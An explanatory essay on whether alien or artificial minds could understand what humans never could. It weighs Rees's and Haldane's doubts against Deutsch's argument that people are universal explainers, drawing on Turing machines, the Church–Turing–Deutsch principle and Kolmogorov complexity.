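# Universal explainers and alien minds: could an advanced civilisation think in ways we could never understand?

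## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

The question is whether an advanced alien civilisation could understand things that humans never could, however long they tried. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and then Britain's Astronomer Royal, thought it quite possible. In an interview for Prospect's *Cosmic man* (2010), he saw no particular reason why brains that evolved to cope with life on the African savannah should be able to understand the deepest levels of reality. Parts of reality may be beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, replies that this is impossible. He holds that all beings able to create explanations without limit are of one kind, universal explainers, and that humans are already among them.

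Rees (2010) returned to the chimp comparison in *In the beginning*, with Einstein's ideas in place of quantum theory. He guessed that people would reach the limits of their understanding in the study of very complex systems, above all their own brains, sooner than in cosmology. He wrote that any beings who watch the sun die, some six billion years from now, will differ from us as much as we differ from an insect. String theory might be easy for them, but he expected that mysteries we can't imagine would baffle them. He used the chimp comparison again when an interviewer for the University of Cambridge asked what questions electronic super-minds would ponder.

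The idea long predates Rees. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) ended the title essay of *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* with the suspicion that the universe is not only stranger than people suppose but "queerer than we can suppose". He reasoned that people have learned to think in two ways, one for dealing with each other and one for dealing with inanimate objects, and can hardly think in any other. So they treat an electron as a thing and God as a person, and run into difficulties with both.

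Haldane's sentence is about the universe, not aliens. The universe might be too strange for any civilisation to understand, including ours, in which case none would be ahead of us in principle. An alien mind would be beyond our understanding only if it could suppose things we can't. Rees takes that further step when he imagines successors who find string theory easy.

### Four ways of being alien

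People who call an alien civilisation incomprehensible can mean several things. They may only mean that it thinks faster or remembers more. If a planet of human beings had brains that ran a thousand times faster than ours, they would get through a century of mathematics in about five weeks, and nobody on Earth could keep up with their journals. But they would have the same concepts, senses and wishes as us, and a reader on Earth with enough years could follow each step.

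A civilisation might instead have concepts that no human could ever learn. No human can give an example of such a concept, so writers compare us to animals. A chimpanzee has eyes and hands much like ours, but no amount of teaching will get it to understand quantum theory. In this scenario, the aliens' concepts would be similarly beyond us. The aliens wouldn't need to think quickly, since even a species that took ten years over every thought could have thoughts we couldn't understand.

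Or the difference might lie in how the aliens perceive and feel. Haldane imagined a philosophical barnacle, fixed to its rock, that can touch whatever its arms reach and see things farther away, but has almost no sense of distance. Ordinary barnacles therefore believe that only what they touch is real, and dismiss sights as "visions". Barnacle mathematicians compare the directions in which several neighbours see the same vision, and calculate a third coordinate for it. When that coordinate falls to about zero, a real object is within reach. No barnacle can picture this third dimension, yet their geometry is the same as ours. Haldane still thought that the senses can affect concepts. He doubted that even a very intelligent dog could arrive at our idea of a neutral, public thing, because to the dog, smell would be the most real property of an object and would nearly always carry an emotion.

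Beings could also differ from us in their wants and customs. Haldane imagined a human race with a breeding season of a few weeks each year, when the sexual instinct wakes and tastes in art, clothing, politics and religion change. He found it hard to see how such people could develop a stable system of moral or political ideas, and guessed that they would be crude materialists, because material objects would be nearly the only things in their lives that stayed the same. Yet they would have human brains and senses, so their chemistry textbooks could match ours even if their laws and marriages bewildered us.

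Real aliens, if there are any, may well differ from us in all these ways at once, but it is still useful to distinguish the ways because people easily confuse them. In the Prospect interview, Rees accepted that alien intellects might be so different that we would not even notice the patterns in their signals. That could happen because the signal is too fast, because it uses a medium we don't monitor, or because the senders don't care whether anyone understands them. Only a message built on concepts we are unable to form would show a limit to human understanding, and if we detect no signals, we can't tell which of these cases we are in.

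### Turing machines, universality and repertoire

Deutsch takes the word "universal" from the theory of computation. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to define precisely what it means to work something out by following rules, so he imagined a simple machine. A *Turing machine* has a paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. It also has a fixed number of internal settings and a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given setting and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which setting to change to.

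For example, a Turing machine that can only add one needs only two rules. Its head starts at the left end of a row of strokes. If the square under the head holds a stroke, the head moves right. If the square is blank, the machine writes a stroke and stops. It turns three strokes into four, and three million into three million and one.

Most Turing machines do only one job. But a machine's list of rules is a string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. Turing designed a universal machine, which takes the description of any other Turing machine, together with that machine's input, and does step by step what that machine would have done. The description on the tape acts as a program, and the same principle lets one laptop do accounts and play chess without being rebuilt. A *universal computer* is a machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right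 program and enough time and memory. The memory condition matters because real computers can run out of memory, while Turing's machine has an endless tape.

The American logician Alonzo Church had meanwhile arrived at an equivalent definition of computing by a different route. The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following fixed rules, with unlimited paper and no ingenuity. Nobody can prove this as a theorem, because "following fixed rules" is an everyday notion and not a mathematical one. The evidence for it is that other mathematicians' definitions of the same notion, some very unlike Turing's, have repeatedly turned out to be equivalent to his.

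The thesis covers calculation by rule. It doesn't imply that a brain is a Turing machine or that all thinking is calculation. A Turing machine also can't answer every precise question. Turing proved that none can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Deutsch also relies on a stronger principle about physics, that a universal computer could simulate any physical object, and that principle needs separate support.

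A machine's *repertoire* is the set of all computations it could perform with suitable programs, however much time and memory they take. Speed is a separate matter. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes ten thousand small multiplications, which would take a person with a pencil a day or two and a laptop a tiny fraction of a second, but the multiplication is in the repertoire of both. A pocket calculator with four function keys divides faster than almost anyone alive, but no increase in speed would let it put a list of names in alphabetical order.

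By definition, all universal computers can compute the same things. The definition doesn't settle whether a human mind is a universal computer, or whether understanding something is the same kind of achievement as computing it.

### Explaining, building and being shut out

Deutsch uses *explanation* to mean an account of what is there, how it behaves and why. In *Constructor Theory*, a talk for the website Edge, he describes the purpose of science in nearly the same words and contrasts it with mere prediction. A good explanation is also hard to vary, meaning that changing part of it spoils its account of the facts. *Book Review*, an online summary of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), gives the example of a claim that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test this claim, but it is easy to vary, because one kilogram could be changed to two without affecting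 the rest of it.

A *universal explainer* is a being that can create any explanation that can be created. Deutsch's everyday word for such a being is "person", whatever it is made of and wherever it lives. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?* (2013), he said that any beings on other planets who can create new explanations "are like us in the most important way". The definition requires much more than the ability to explain some things, so Deutsch needs an argument that beings with that ability can create any possible explanation.

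The *universal constructor* is the counterpart for making things. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, defines a constructor as anything that can cause a change in other physical systems and keep its ability to cause that change again. Factories and chemical catalysts are approximate examples. Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026), in *Tests of constructor theory*, describe the universal constructor as a programmable machine that can perform every physically possible task. The mathematician John von Neumann modelled the idea on Turing's universal computer. *Origins of Life* (2017) says it is still an open problem whether a true universal constructor could exist, even in principle. Admirers of Deutsch sometimes call humans universal constructors, as *Book Review* does. That claim is about what people could build and is separate from the claim about what they could understand.

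A mind is *cognitively closed* to a true theory or concept if the mind's make-up prevents it from ever grasping it. The philosopher Colin McGinn popularised the term *cognitive closure*. A mind closed to one theory may still be open to many others. Closure differs from ignorance because it would remain even with more evidence, better teaching and unlimited time.

### The two positions

Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers and that any aliens capable of science would be too. If so, no idea is as far beyond humans as trigonometry is beyond a chimpanzee, as *Book Review* puts it. He means that no explanation is off limits in principle to people who can keep working at it with pencils, libraries and computers. He doesn't claim that a given person will one day understand a given theory, or that anybody ever understands anything completely. His position rules out alien concepts that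 humans could never understand, and it treats our lack of speed and memory as something tools can make up for. It allows aliens to have senses and feelings quite unlike ours, provided that these put no explanation out of human reach. Deutsch also believes in objective truths in ethics and aesthetics, which might lead him to expect some agreement between civilisations about what they want, but a reader could reject that and accept everything else he says about explainers.

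The opposing view is that human understanding probably has a limit, and that a mind built differently might understand things we can't. Rees and Haldane both lean this way, though Rees presents it as a possibility and Haldane called it a suspicion. Philosophers such as McGinn and Thomas Nagel have developed versions of the claim that our minds are limited. The argument is that evolution shaped the human brain for other purposes, so it would be remarkably lucky if the brain could understand everything. This view, too, is mainly about concepts. It doesn't depend on aliens thinking faster than we do, and it implies nothing definite about what they would value. Someone who thinks human understanding has no limit could still expect to find alien customs senseless.

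Haldane does not fit neatly in this camp. He imagined a creature that senses seventy octaves of vibration and knows substances and temperatures immediately, but has to work out shapes and positions by long deduction. He then remarked that some of the ablest physicists of the 1920s were already in its position, since they took the frequencies of radiation as their data and built up matter from there. Shortly before the sentence about the queer universe, he also predicted that people would one day really look at existence from the point of view of non-human minds.

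## What is the argument that all universal explainers are alike?

Deutsch gave his fullest answer to Rees in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), mainly in chapters 3, 6 and 7. In chapter 3 he quotes Rees's remark about the chimpanzee and quantum theory, and replies that it "cannot be so". His one-paragraph reply contains two arguments, one based on the theory of computation and the other on the idea that the world is explicable at all. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other, so they need separate treatment.

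Universal explainers are alike by definition, since all of them can create every possible explanation. Deutsch has to show that people are among them.

### The argument from computation

Deutsch's first argument concerns what a brain could do with the right program. In steps:

1. Creating or understanding an explanation is a way of processing information, and all information processing is computation.
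2. All universal computers have the same repertoire, and no other computer, alien brains included, has a larger one.
3. Human brains are universal computers.
4. Another mind could therefore surpass ours only in speed, in memory or in what it already knows.
5. People can make up for a lack of speed and memory with tools, and they can learn what they don't yet know.
6. So no mind can understand anything that people are in principle unable to understand.

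Tools as simple as pencil and paper can extend what a person is able to think through. Deutsch quotes a saying he credits to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Few people could hold a three-hundred-page proof in their head, but they can check it on paper line by line. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch said that people could raise their speed and memory to the level of any other entity in the universe, because they could use the same technology. He accepted that practical limits would remain. For example, the travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and for many lists nobody could finish the calculation within the age of the universe.

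Deutsch has applied the argument to machines as well as aliens. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) considered the worry that artificial minds might become so good at thinking that humans would be like insects to them. He answered that human brains can think anything such machines can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

Some philosophers doubt that the brain is a computer. John Searle noted that people had compared it to gears, hydraulic pipes, steam engines and telephone exchanges, and he saw no more reason to take the computer comparison literally than the earlier ones. Eliason's reading notes, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, quote Deutsch's reply that a computer, unlike a steam engine, can simulate everything else. Deutsch therefore considers it a matter of known physics that a computer could do whatever neurons do.

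That answer shows that a computer could do what a brain does. The third step of the argument requires the reverse, that a brain can do what any computer does. This is plausible because anyone with a pencil, enough paper and a great deal of patience can follow the rules of a Turing machine by hand. Following the rules may not amount to understanding anything, but the first step assumes that it does.

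### The argument from explicability

The second argument doesn't mention computers:

1. The world is explicable, meaning that every regularity in nature has an explanation.
2. Suppose that superhuman minds could explain some part of the world and people could not, whatever tools they used.
3. That part of the world would then be inexplicable to people.
4. To claim that part of the world is inexplicable is to appeal to the supernatural, and people would have no grounds for preferring one such claim to another.
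5. So people should reject the supposition.

In chapter 3, Deutsch compares the idea of a realm that only superhumans can explain to the Greek myth of Persephone. In the myth, winter comes because Persephone must spend part of each year in the underworld, and her mother Demeter grieves until she returns. A storyteller could replace grief with anger, or Persephone with another goddess, and the story would explain winter equally well. Deutsch thinks the superhuman realm is just as arbitrary. He writes that if we were willing to believe in such a realm, we need never have given up the old gods. The blog Psybertron quotes a blunter version of the argument, which treats even the idea of beings who are to us as we are to animals as a belief in the supernatural.

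### How a system can jump to universality

It would be odd if evolution had stopped exactly at the point where a mind can understand everything, as the writer Sam Harris said to Deutsch in a December 2015 interview. Harris, who published the interview as *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), said that on Deutsch's view "we just barely crossed the finish line into infinity."

Deutsch had tried to make this less odd in chapter 6. He argues that systems which improve gradually sometimes make a sudden large gain and come to cover everything in some domain. He calls this the *jump to universality*. Number systems are his clearest example. The largest of the seven basic Roman numerals is M, a thousand, so without further symbols a scribe would need a thousand Ms to write a million. He could invent a sign for a million, but he would then have the same trouble with a billion, because however many signs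 he added, one would always be the largest. In our system a digit's value depends on its position, so ten digits are enough to write any whole number.

Writing made a similar jump. In a script with one picture per word, every new word needs a new picture. An alphabet has signs for sounds, so a couple of dozen letters can spell even words not yet coined. Deutsch reports that some historians think the alphabet was invented only once, by predecessors of the Phoenicians, and that every later alphabet descends from it or was inspired by it.

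Deutsch also finds a jump in biology. In the genetic code, three-letter groups of DNA stand for amino acids, which cells string together into proteins. The code took its present form when all life was single-celled. Oak trees and elephants now use almost the same code, so it could already specify far more than the organisms alive at the time.

Charles Babbage first designed the Difference Engine, a machine of gears that could only calculate certain mathematical tables. He then designed the Analytical Engine, which took its instructions from punched cards and would have been a universal computer if he had built it. The change in design was small compared with the increase in what the machine could have computed.

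Deutsch adds that only digital systems make such jumps. Small errors build up over a long process, and in a system of continuous quantities nothing distinguishes an error from a correct value. A system with a fixed set of symbols can correct a slightly smudged 7 back to a 7 at every step, so the process can go on indefinitely.

These examples show that a small change can sometimes have unlimited results. But each system is universal only within some domain, and that domain may be limited. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but no finite decimal exactly equals one third. So even if human thought did make such a jump, we would still need to know how large its domain is.

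### Why people might have made the jump

Deutsch's account of the human case starts with imitation. Suppose a child watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it. To copy this usefully, the child has to guess what the person is trying to do and how each action helps. Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also needs a way to criticise and replace them. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that all knowledge grows by such conjecture and criticism. Deutsch concludes that a child learns to make fire, or to speak a language, using the same ability that creates new science.

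He thinks evolution favoured this ability because it helped people to keep the knowledge their elders already had, not because it led to inventions. For hundreds of thousands of years hardly anyone invented anything, so a talent for invention can't have helped many people to have more children. If he is right, people became able to explain new things as a side effect of becoming good at copying existing knowledge. This fits the general pattern of chapter 6. A scribe who simplifies a script to save trouble, for example, isn't trying to make it able to write every possible word.

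Deutsch's evidence is that human explanations now extend far beyond anything that mattered to our ancestors. His example in a TED talk was a quasar, where matter collapsing towards a black hole sends out jets at close to the speed of light (Deutsch, 2005). Such a jet is about as unlike a human brain as anything could be, yet people have a working model of it, with the same mathematical relationships and the same chain of causes, and the model keeps getting better.

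Haldane would have called science's four centuries of success good luck, and so would the biologist Richard Dawkins, whom Deutsch treats as Haldane's ally on this point. They expect the luck to end. Deutsch thinks we should expect such success if people are universal explainers. But we should also expect it if people can understand a great deal but not everything, because science would naturally begin with the things they can understand, so we can't tell from the success which possibility is true.

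Being able to guess why someone is gathering kindling is also a long way from being able to guess anything. Deutsch can't explain how people got from one to the other, since he says we have little explanation of how creativity works. We can identify the rule that made some numeral systems universal, but nobody can yet identify a corresponding change in the human brain.

### Could anyone teach a chicken?

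In a harsher version of Rees's comparison, Harris suggested that a superintelligent alien who came to Earth to teach us everything might get no further than a person teaching quantum computation to a chicken. Deutsch answered by asking what the chicken lacks. Its neurons are probably not much slower than ours, but it certainly has too little memory, and it doesn't know how to learn a language or what an explanation is.

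He thought a chimpanzee was a more interesting case. Its brain is not much smaller than ours, and he guessed that it could hold the knowledge of how to learn a language. But the only way to put that knowledge there would be some kind of surgery on a tiny scale, which he thought would presumably be very immoral. If someone did it, the chimpanzee would in effect be a person and could create knowledge as people do.

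Rees treats the gap between chimpanzees and people as a difference in brain capacity, and imagines a further gap of the same kind above us. If Deutsch's guess is right, the first gap is mainly a difference in programs. An alien teaching us would then be quite different from a person teaching a chimpanzee, because we already have the program for learning and the chimpanzee doesn't. If the alien's lesson were too big for our brains, say a terabyte when we have room for a hundred gigabytes, Deutsch's solution would be to add memory.

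But if a chimpanzee's brain could hold the right program and still has never explained anything, then a brain with enough capacity isn't automatically an explainer. So Deutsch has to show more than that our brains are universal computers. He also has to show that the program people actually run to create explanations has no gaps. He can't appeal to surgery here, since surgery would also make quantum theory accessible to chimpanzees. Harris made a related point, that there must be some lower bound of ability below which people would be shut out of science. Deutsch agreed but said the bound was set by knowledge and culture rather than inherited hardware.

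### From explaining to building

In chapter 3 Deutsch connects understanding with power. He says that any physical change, with given resources and in a given time, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. In the interview he called this the *momentous dichotomy* and said there is no third possibility. If a change were permitted but unachievable whatever anybody knew, that would itself be a regularity in nature with an explanation in terms of natural laws, so those laws would forbid the change after all.

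Harris wondered whether this was a trick of words, like the old argument that a perfect being must exist because existing is part of being perfect. He imagined two surgeons on an island with a friend who has appendicitis. They know everything about removing an appendix, but every material on the island is as soft as cheese, so they can't make a scalpel. No law of nature forbids appendectomies, yet they can't perform one. Deutsch replied that this limit does come from the laws of physics, because no knowledge could turn those materials into instruments in time. He wanted to exclude limits that had no connection with the rest of physics, such as a barrier that stopped anyone from ever leaving the solar system.

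This answer saves the dichotomy but leaves it with less content. If every barrier that nobody can cross counts as a law of nature or a consequence of one, it is hard to imagine a discovery that would refute the dichotomy. What remains is the expectation that barriers have explanations, and a limit on human understanding could have one. Perhaps the laws of physics, together with the structure of our brains, prevent us from ever grasping a particular theory.

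Deutsch's best-known illustration is an imaginary cube of space between the galaxies, as big as the solar system. The 2005 talk describes it as cold, dark and emptier than the best vacuum on Earth. Creating knowledge without limit requires matter, energy and evidence, and Deutsch argues that even this cube has enough of all three. He calculates that it contains about a million tons of matter, nearly all hydrogen, which is more than enough for a space station with a colony of scientists. They would have to fuse the hydrogen into heavier elements, which would also supply their power. A telescope would show them galaxies in every direction, and they could build particle accelerators and learn physics and chemistry. Only biological fieldwork would be difficult, because a return journey to the nearest planet with life would take several hundred million years.

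Deutsch told Harris that the cube will never contain anything but hydrogen unless knowledge gets there in some physical form. He imagined sending a universal constructor, which he compared to a 3D printer. It would sweep up the gas, turn it into other elements, build the station and then produce people, who would carry on from there. He admitted that nobody knows how small such a device could be.

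Deutsch concludes from the dichotomy and the cube that people are universal constructors as well as universal explainers. If a civilisation needs only the right knowledge to bring about any change the laws of physics permit, and people can create any knowledge, then people can bring about any such change, using machines for what they can't do by hand. In *The Philosophy of Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2013) later proposed the same division into possible and impossible changes as a basis for fundamental physics.

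He also uses the connection against Haldane. The limits of most adaptations depend on where they evolved; an eagle's wing works only in air. Explanations let people transform their surroundings, so Deutsch expects only the universal laws to limit what they can do. But a change can be achievable "given the right knowledge" even if a particular species could never create that knowledge. Chimpanzees, for example, will never build a radio. Likewise, the dichotomy would still hold if an alien civilisation filled the cube with machines whose principles no human could grasp. Deutsch therefore can't use the dichotomy to prove that people can explain everything, because applying it to people already assumes that they can.

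### Would a superhuman realm be supernatural?

The argument from explicability has a similar problem. Deutsch moves from "people can't explain this" to "this is inexplicable", which is a different claim. A chimpanzee who could argue might reason the same way and conclude that anything chimpanzees can't explain is magic. It would be wrong about transistors, which humans can explain using quantum theory. Humans who reason this way avoid the mistake only if humans can explain everything explicable. Deutsch set out to prove that, so his argument, taken alone, begs the question.

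In *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review for Physics Today, the physicist Barnum (2012) summarises Deutsch as arguing that all regularities in nature have explanations and that problems are therefore solvable. This argument has a gap, because an explanation might exist that we cannot find.

Deutsch could reply that no real chimpanzee makes this argument, because chimpanzees don't explain anything. We have observed animals that create no explanations and people who create many, but no creature known to explain some things well and be unable ever to explain others, so the talking chimpanzee may be impossible. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but humans are the only species we know of that explains things, and if there were things we could never explain, we might not be able to tell.

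He has a better reply if he treats the argument as advice about which ideas to take seriously. He told Harris that his reasoning was "an explanatory one", and that he couldn't prove its conclusion. He compared the demand for proof with the creationist's question of how we know that the Earth didn't begin 6,000 years ago. No evidence could distinguish that theory from one in which the Earth began 7,000 years ago, which is a reason to drop both. A supposed limit on human understanding can be moved just as easily. Whenever a science stalls, someone can say that it has reached the limit, and when it advances again, they can say that the limit is a little further on.

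The history of physics gives this reply some force. Superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold metals, puzzled physicists from 1911 until three of them explained it in 1957. Anyone who concluded in 1950 that the human brain could not understand it would have been proved wrong within seven years. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, John Horgan called Deutsch's hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible "delusional thinking". Deutsch can fairly ask how Horgan would know that a problem is permanently beyond us and not just taking a long time to solve.

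Still, having a good reason not to blame a particular failure on our brains doesn't show that our brains have no limits. Nor would a limit have to be arbitrary or supernatural. People can't see ultraviolet light, for example, mainly because the lens of the eye absorbs it. A future science of the brain might explain equally well why brains like ours can't form a certain kind of concept.

Deutsch's best reply here is to return to the argument from computation. If our brains are universal computers, a limit of this kind can't come from the basic operations they perform. It would have to come from something other than speed, memory or missing knowledge, and he can ask his opponents to say what. This is a serious challenge to anyone who says only that there might be something we could never understand. But the argument from explicability then depends on the argument from computation, so it no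 longer provides independent support. If a mind could compute everything and still be unable to understand some things, both arguments fail.

### What Deutsch marks as a guess

Deutsch is more confident about some of these claims than others. He treats the universality of computation as established physics, and when Harris objected to what followed from it, Deutsch replied that this was a conclusion, not a thesis. He is more careful about minds. He said it was a guess that a chimpanzee's brain could hold the knowledge needed for language, and in chapter 7 he also calls it a guess that every true artificial intelligence would be a person.

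Deutsch uses "true AI" to mean a program that can think in general, as Turing had in mind, rather than one built for a special purpose. He illustrated the difference with chess. Programmers had improved chess programs by narrowing their search more and more to moves likely to win. A true AI would be free to play for the most interesting position, refuse to play, or invent another game. If Popper was right that conjecture and criticism are the only way to create explanations, every thinking being creates them in fundamentally the same way, whatever its body is made of. Deutsch concludes that we should call all such beings people, and he told Harris that true AIs would have a culture, which at first would be ours.

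He adds that nobody could prove from the starting state of such a program what it will never think. The only way to find out would be to run it. This unpredictability doesn't make the program unlimited, since there might be ideas it can never reach even though no one can prove which they are.

Deutsch's guess about the number of jumps to universality matters most for aliens. In chapter 7 he says there could conceivably be other levels of universality between an AI and a universal explainer, and perhaps a separate level for consciousness. He tentatively assumes that there are none, because all these abilities seem to have arrived together in humans and he knows of no plausible argument that they can exist separately. He also says that we have little explanation of any of them.

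The theory of computation shows that intermediate levels can exist. A machine whose only memory is a stack, where it can read and remove only the top item, can check whether every bracket in a text of any length has its partner. It can't check whether consecutive rows of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s are all the same length. With a second stack, it becomes as powerful as a Turing machine. Someone who had seen only the one-stack machine and simpler ones might well have thought that the jump had already happened.

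Reviewers have reacted differently to this mixture of proof and conjecture. Barnum found many of the book's arguments persuasive, but complained that Deutsch's own *fallibilism*, the view that even our best theories probably contain mistakes, undermines some of his claims. Barnum was thinking mainly of Deutsch's claims about quantum theory, but the same worry applies to a permanent conclusion about human understanding that rests on present-day physics. In a New York Times review quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *An intriguing new book* (2011), the philosopher David Albert called the book "brilliant and exhilarating and profoundly eccentric". Albert thought Deutsch was offering a mood, informed by deep reflection on the best science, rather than a live scientific hypothesis.

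That criticism seems too harsh on the argument from computation, whose claims are definite enough to check one by one. It is fairer to the assumption that human abilities arrived in a single jump. If there is a level between ordinary thinking and universal explanation, people could be on it, and some alien civilisation could be one level higher.

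## What does the theory of universal computation prove about minds?

The argument from computation relies on results that mathematicians and physicists mostly obtained for other purposes. Some are theorems, one is a conjecture about physics, and one is closer to a research plan. People can easily overestimate what these results establish about brains.

### One machine that imitates all the others

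*On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) turns a machine's list of rules into a string of letters so that another machine can imitate it. DA stands for the machine's first setting, DAA for its second, and so on. D stands for a blank square, DC for the digit 0 and DCC for the digit 1. R stands for a move to the right, and a semicolon ends each rule.

His first example was a machine that prints 0 and 1 in turn for ever. He left an empty square after each digit, but without those gaps the machine needs only two rules:

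- In setting 1, on a blank square, write 0, move right and change to setting 2.
- In setting 2, on a blank square, write 1, move right and change to setting 1.

In Turing's code these become DADDCRDAA; and DAADDCCRDA;. He then replaced each letter and semicolon with a digit, so every machine has a number. This one's number is 313325311731133225317.

The universal machine starts with the coded rules on its tape and keeps a record of the other machine after them. Each entry gives the contents of the other machine's tape, with the current setting inserted before the square under the head. The first entry is DA D, meaning setting 1 on a blank square. The universal machine compares this entry with the beginning of each rule until it finds a match, here with the first rule. It then copies the entry with the changes that the rule specifies and gets DC DAA D, which is a 0 followed by setting 2 on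 a new blank square. That matches the second rule, so the next entry is DC DCC DA D, which now contains a 0 and a 1. The whole routine consists of finding, marking, comparing and copying strings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, and it would also work for a machine with a billion rules.

The imitation is slower than the original, but not necessarily by much. According to a theorem in *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on Turing machines, a good universal machine can reproduce a run of T steps in about C × T × log T steps, where C depends on the other machine but not on the length of the run. For a million steps, the logarithm is only about 20. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out that Turing's own design was slower, because it could multiply the running time by the size of all the other machine's data.

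Some universal machines have only about two dozen rules. For forty years nobody knew whether such small machines had to be hopelessly slow, until *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines* proved that they don't. A person can easily follow so few rules by hand, which supports Deutsch's argument about pencil and paper. But the simplicity of these machines also means that a device far too simple to understand anything can perform the same computations as a physicist.

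Turing had a more direct argument about people. He imagined a clerk who calculates on squared paper, takes in only a limited number of squares at a glance and has a limited number of states of mind. He reasoned that if there were infinitely many states, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. Each step depends only on what the clerk sees and their current state of mind, so a machine with one setting for each state of mind could do the same work. Turing added that the limit on states of mind doesn't seriously restrict what the clerk can calculate, because the clerk can avoid complicated states by writing more on the paper.

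The clerk in this argument could be an alien who takes in a million squares at a glance and has more states of mind than there are people on Earth. As long as both numbers are finite, a Turing machine can do the same calculations, and so can a patient human with enough paper. But the argument covers only calculation by rule, and an alien brain might get its answers in some other way.

### A conjecture about physics

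Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, dealt with that possibility by considering physical systems instead of a clerk. He proposed what is now called the *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle*, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could exist. The computer has to work "by finite means", so at each step only a finite part of it moves, under a rule that can be written out in full. A perfect simulation gives the same outputs as the real system for the same inputs, with the same probabilities.

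Turing's machine fails this test in classical physics. A classical system can vary continuously, so it has more possible states than there are finite strings of symbols to describe them. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer, whose memory units can be in combinations of 0 and 1. He argued that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, roughly one with a limited number of states that measurements could distinguish. The theory of black holes suggests that real objects are like this, because it limits the number of distinguishable states inside a surface of a given area. By the formula Deutsch quotes, a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, big enough for a human brain, can hold at most about 10⁶⁸ bits.

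If the principle is true, a universal quantum computer could simulate every brain, human or alien. The principle would also limit what alien minds could compute, because no program can exceed the computational abilities of a universal Turing machine, as Deutsch said in Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*.

The argument that people can reach the limit of what is computable still depends on giving them pencil and paper. A person with a pencil is a classical computer, but Deutsch found that classical and quantum computers compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. An alien with a quantum computer for a brain could therefore be far quicker than us at some tasks, but it couldn't compute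 any function that we couldn't. It could also generate truly random numbers, which a Turing machine can't, but it is hard to see how that would help anyone understand a theory.

Deutsch wrote that whether nature obeys the principle must remain an open question until physicists understand the universe better. *Quantum gravity computers* offers as evidence the many successful simulations of things such as bridges and cars in wind tunnels. But these simulations are approximations, and engineers check only the features they care about, so the evidence supports a weaker principle than the one Deutsch proposed.

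The evidence for the Church–Turing thesis also does not carry over to claims about what physical systems can compute. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* separates the two, since the thesis could be true even if some physical process could compute something that following rules could not. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* therefore rejects Deutsch's view that his principle underlies the thesis, but credits the principle with leading him to the quantum computer.

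*Hypercomputation* means computing something that no Turing machine can compute. Deutsch saw nothing paradoxical in it. A physical theory might predict that a device can tell, within a fixed time, whether any given program will ever stop. Physicists could test the theory by running programs on ordinary computers. If a program stopped that the device had classed as never stopping, the theory would be false. If the theory survived every test and explained other things as well, physicists would have good reason to believe it and to give up the limits that Turing found. *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* describes quantum measurements that would achieve hypercomputation if anyone could perform them. It also notes that some natural processes may need infinitely many dimensions, which Deutsch's proof doesn't cover.

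If hypercomputation is possible, an alien brain might use it to produce answers that people could never work out with pencil and paper. People could presumably build a hypercomputer too, once they knew the physics, and get the same answers, but they might not understand why those answers were correct.

Some critics doubt that the principle helps even with ordinary brains. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) considers the argument that a universal quantum computer could simulate the brain because the brain is a physical system, and replies that nobody can model the total behaviour of such a complex system in this way. If this means that we could never write the program, Deutsch can agree, because the principle only implies that a suitable program exists. He told Pinker that the real problem is creating the knowledge to write it. If it means that no such program exists, then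 the brain is a counterexample to the principle, and the critics need to identify the physical process in the brain that a universal computer could not simulate.

Another limitation is that perfect simulation is defined by matching inputs and outputs. The internal workings don't have to match, as *Simulation Quantization* (2014) stresses. A perfect simulation of an alien could therefore reach the same answers as the alien in a different way.

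### How much longer can a translation be?

Two universal languages can describe the same things, but a theory that is short in one might be very long in the other. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. That length depends on the programming language, and the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two standard universal languages A and B, there is a fixed number c such that, for every string x,

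K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in A that reads and runs programs in B. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x. So c need be no larger than the length of the interpreter, plus at most a few bits to mark where it ends, and c is the same for every x. As Dewey (2014) explains in *Additively efficient universal computers*, this lets mathematicians state results about program length that hold for any such language, up to a constant.

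Suppose that aliens think in language B and we think in language A. Their theory of gravity takes 1,000 bits, about as much as one English sentence, and the shortest interpreter for B written in A takes a million. The theorem guarantees that a version exists in A of at most 1,001,000 bits, or about 21,000 words. Our version might be a thousand times as long as theirs, and nearly all of it would be about how aliens think rather than about gravity.

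We would need the interpreter only once, though. Another ten thousand alien theories of the same length would add ten million bits, and the interpreter would then be less than a tenth of the total.

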